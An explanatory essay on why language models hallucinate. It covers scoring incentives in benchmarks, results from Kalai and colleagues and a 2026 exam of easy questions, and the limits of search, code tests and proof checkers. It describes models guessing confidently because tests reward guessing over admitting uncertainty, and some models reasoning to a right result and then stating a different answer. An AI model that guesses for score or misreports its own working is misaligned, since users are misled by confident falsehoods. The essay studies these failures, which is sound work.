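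For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from facts that occur exactly once in the training text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If so many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A classic estimate associated with Alan Turing puts the chance that the next birthday question is about someone whose birthday is not in the text at 200/1,000, or 20%. A calibrated model that answers such questions should therefore be wrong at least about 20% of the time. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times. The argument extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which did not account for prompts or for answers such as "I don't know".

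The theorem applies to models after their first stage of training, and it assumes that the facts follow no pattern. It doesn't imply that a finished product must give false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and decline everything else. It would make no errors, though it would be poorly calibrated as a model of text.

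### When a guess is worth making

Later training could teach models to decline more often, but most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

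p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats silence when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the expected score for different values of p and L.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With no penalty, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right beats silence. With a penalty of 3 points, answering pays only above 75%. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

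OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The table's last two columns give the score per 100 questions, first with no penalty and then with a 3-point penalty.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | No penalty | 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −56 |
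| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Still, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. Neither was told about a penalty, so these results don't show how well they could have adjusted to one.

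In the 2026 version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question. They also tried a simple check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA in all four models. It also reduced right answers, because a model sometimes withheld one when its other attempt was wrong, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check.

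Kalai and colleagues make a good case that common tests reward guessing. They don't show how many false answers this causes, and companies can train for other goals. For example, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than an older model. Better incentives would also give a model a reason to admit that it doesn't know a fact, but they wouldn't supply the fact.

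### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues published a test of whether models are reliable on questions that are easy for people. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with a starting question and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names or the layout of an image. For example, one family asks for the colours of certain letters in a picture of a sign. The models had to answer without search or code.

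Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each question. From these they estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would get a whole family of four questions right on all 16 tries, four per question. The table shows the five best models. The last two columns give the share of families with all 16 tries right in two groups of tasks.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16: maths and symbols | All 16: vision |
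|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

The five models average 97% on a single try and get all 16 tries right on 86% of questions. If their errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). So the errors cluster on particular questions. With four tries at a question, GPT-6.2 Astra failed every time on about 2.1% of questions and had mixed results on only 0.4%. Asking it twice would expose few of these errors, unless its wrong answers differed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models in the main comparison, had mixed results on 31% of questions, so asking it repeatedly would expose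 many more errors.

A second model may not help much either, because different models often fail on the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, while the other three caused few errors. In most families that a leading model failed, it only ever got one question wrong. So the models usually have the skill a family requires, but something about a particular question makes them fail.

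Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mainly misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. An AI model classified the causes, so the figure is approximate, though a second model's classifications matched in 84% of cases. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

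Models of late 2026 are much better at the kind of text puzzle that older chatbots failed, but they often need to write out their reasoning. On maths and symbol tasks, which include reversing strings and sorting lists, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 tries right in 57.2% of families at its low reasoning setting and 98.3% at its highest. Across the 18 models, a higher setting raised this share by an average of 28.5 percentage points on tasks with strict constraints, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects in images.

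Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made an error while carrying out a simple text procedure, mostly among the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result in writing and then gave a different final answer. Comparing that answer with the working above it would have revealed the error, so these models either didn't make the comparison or ignored its result.

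The visual errors are harder to interpret because the exam records only answers, which fit two explanations. The network may lose track of a partly hidden object while it processes an image, which leaves it nothing accurate to compare its answer with. Or the activations may contain the right count but the model doesn't use it, as seems to happen with repeated words. More reasoning won't help in the first case and might not help in the second. Zooming in on part of the image might help in either case, but the exam didn't allow it.

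The exam also doesn't show that the best models are worse than people at simple questions. Individual people without tools got 90.8% of the starting questions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three out of four people answered correctly. Nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row. The questions aren't typical of everyday use either, because each had caused at least one error in earlier models.

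### Search, code and proof checkers

An outside check can help when a model's own information is missing, wrong or unused. The Manhattan taxi model, for example, made fewer illegal turns when a separate program supplied the taxi's true position. A simpler program could have rejected every illegal turn, but the taxi could still have got lost on legal streets. Similarly, a program with the rules of chess can reject every illegal move a chatbot suggests and still accept a terrible legal one.

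Retrieval gives a model documents to read before it answers. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucinations, but they point out that a model graded on accuracy still has a reason to guess when the search finds nothing. Suppose a search finds the right page for 90 out of 100 questions, and the model reads the answer off correctly 95% of the time. It then gets 85.5 right and 4.5 wrong. On the remaining ten questions, it can guess or decline:

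| When the search finds nothing | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses and is right on 2 of 10 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| The model declines | 85.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

Declining removes almost two thirds of the errors but lowers accuracy by two points.

Retrieval can also introduce errors. A search for somebody's birthday may return a page about another person with the same name, and a model that copies the date will cite a source for a wrong answer. Agreement between a model and a document is weak evidence if both repeat the same mistake. If many websites claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a model may have learned the claim from some of them and then find others that repeat it. A second source helps only if its information came from elsewhere.

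Running code suits tasks with an exact procedure. A one-line program counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly no matter how the model splits the word into tokens. A web search would probably not help. But the model has to give the program the right input. If a user asks about "strawberrry" with an extra R, and the model corrects the spelling when it writes the code, the program will count the letters in the wrong word.

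Programs can also test other programs, and a test is only as good as the cases it covers. Imagine that a model writes a function that returns 1 if a letter appears in a word and 0 if it doesn't. The function passes every test on "cat", "dog" and "house", because none of these words repeats a letter, and fails on the Ps in "apple". More tests help, but rare faults are hard to find by chance. If a fault affects a share f of inputs, then

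chance that n random tests all miss it = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 50 random tests will miss it about 61% of the time, and 300 will miss it about 5% of the time. Weak tests matter in training as well as in use. SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, counts a repair as correct if it passes a set of tests, even if it leaves an untested fault in place.

Formal proof checking provides the strongest guarantee of the three. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so a fluent but invalid argument fails. This works even for proofs far beyond what most readers could verify themselves. Kelly and colleagues cite two examples of recent progress by language models: formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.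 In the same few months, leading models were still miscounting objects in pictures, where they had no comparable check on what they saw.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not be what the user meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets customers withdraw more than they have, and a model writes the condition as

balance − withdrawal ≥ 0

If both amounts are natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The condition then holds for every withdrawal, however large, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of it. The bank intended to require that the withdrawal be no larger than the balance. A proof checker can't detect the difference because it is given only the formula.
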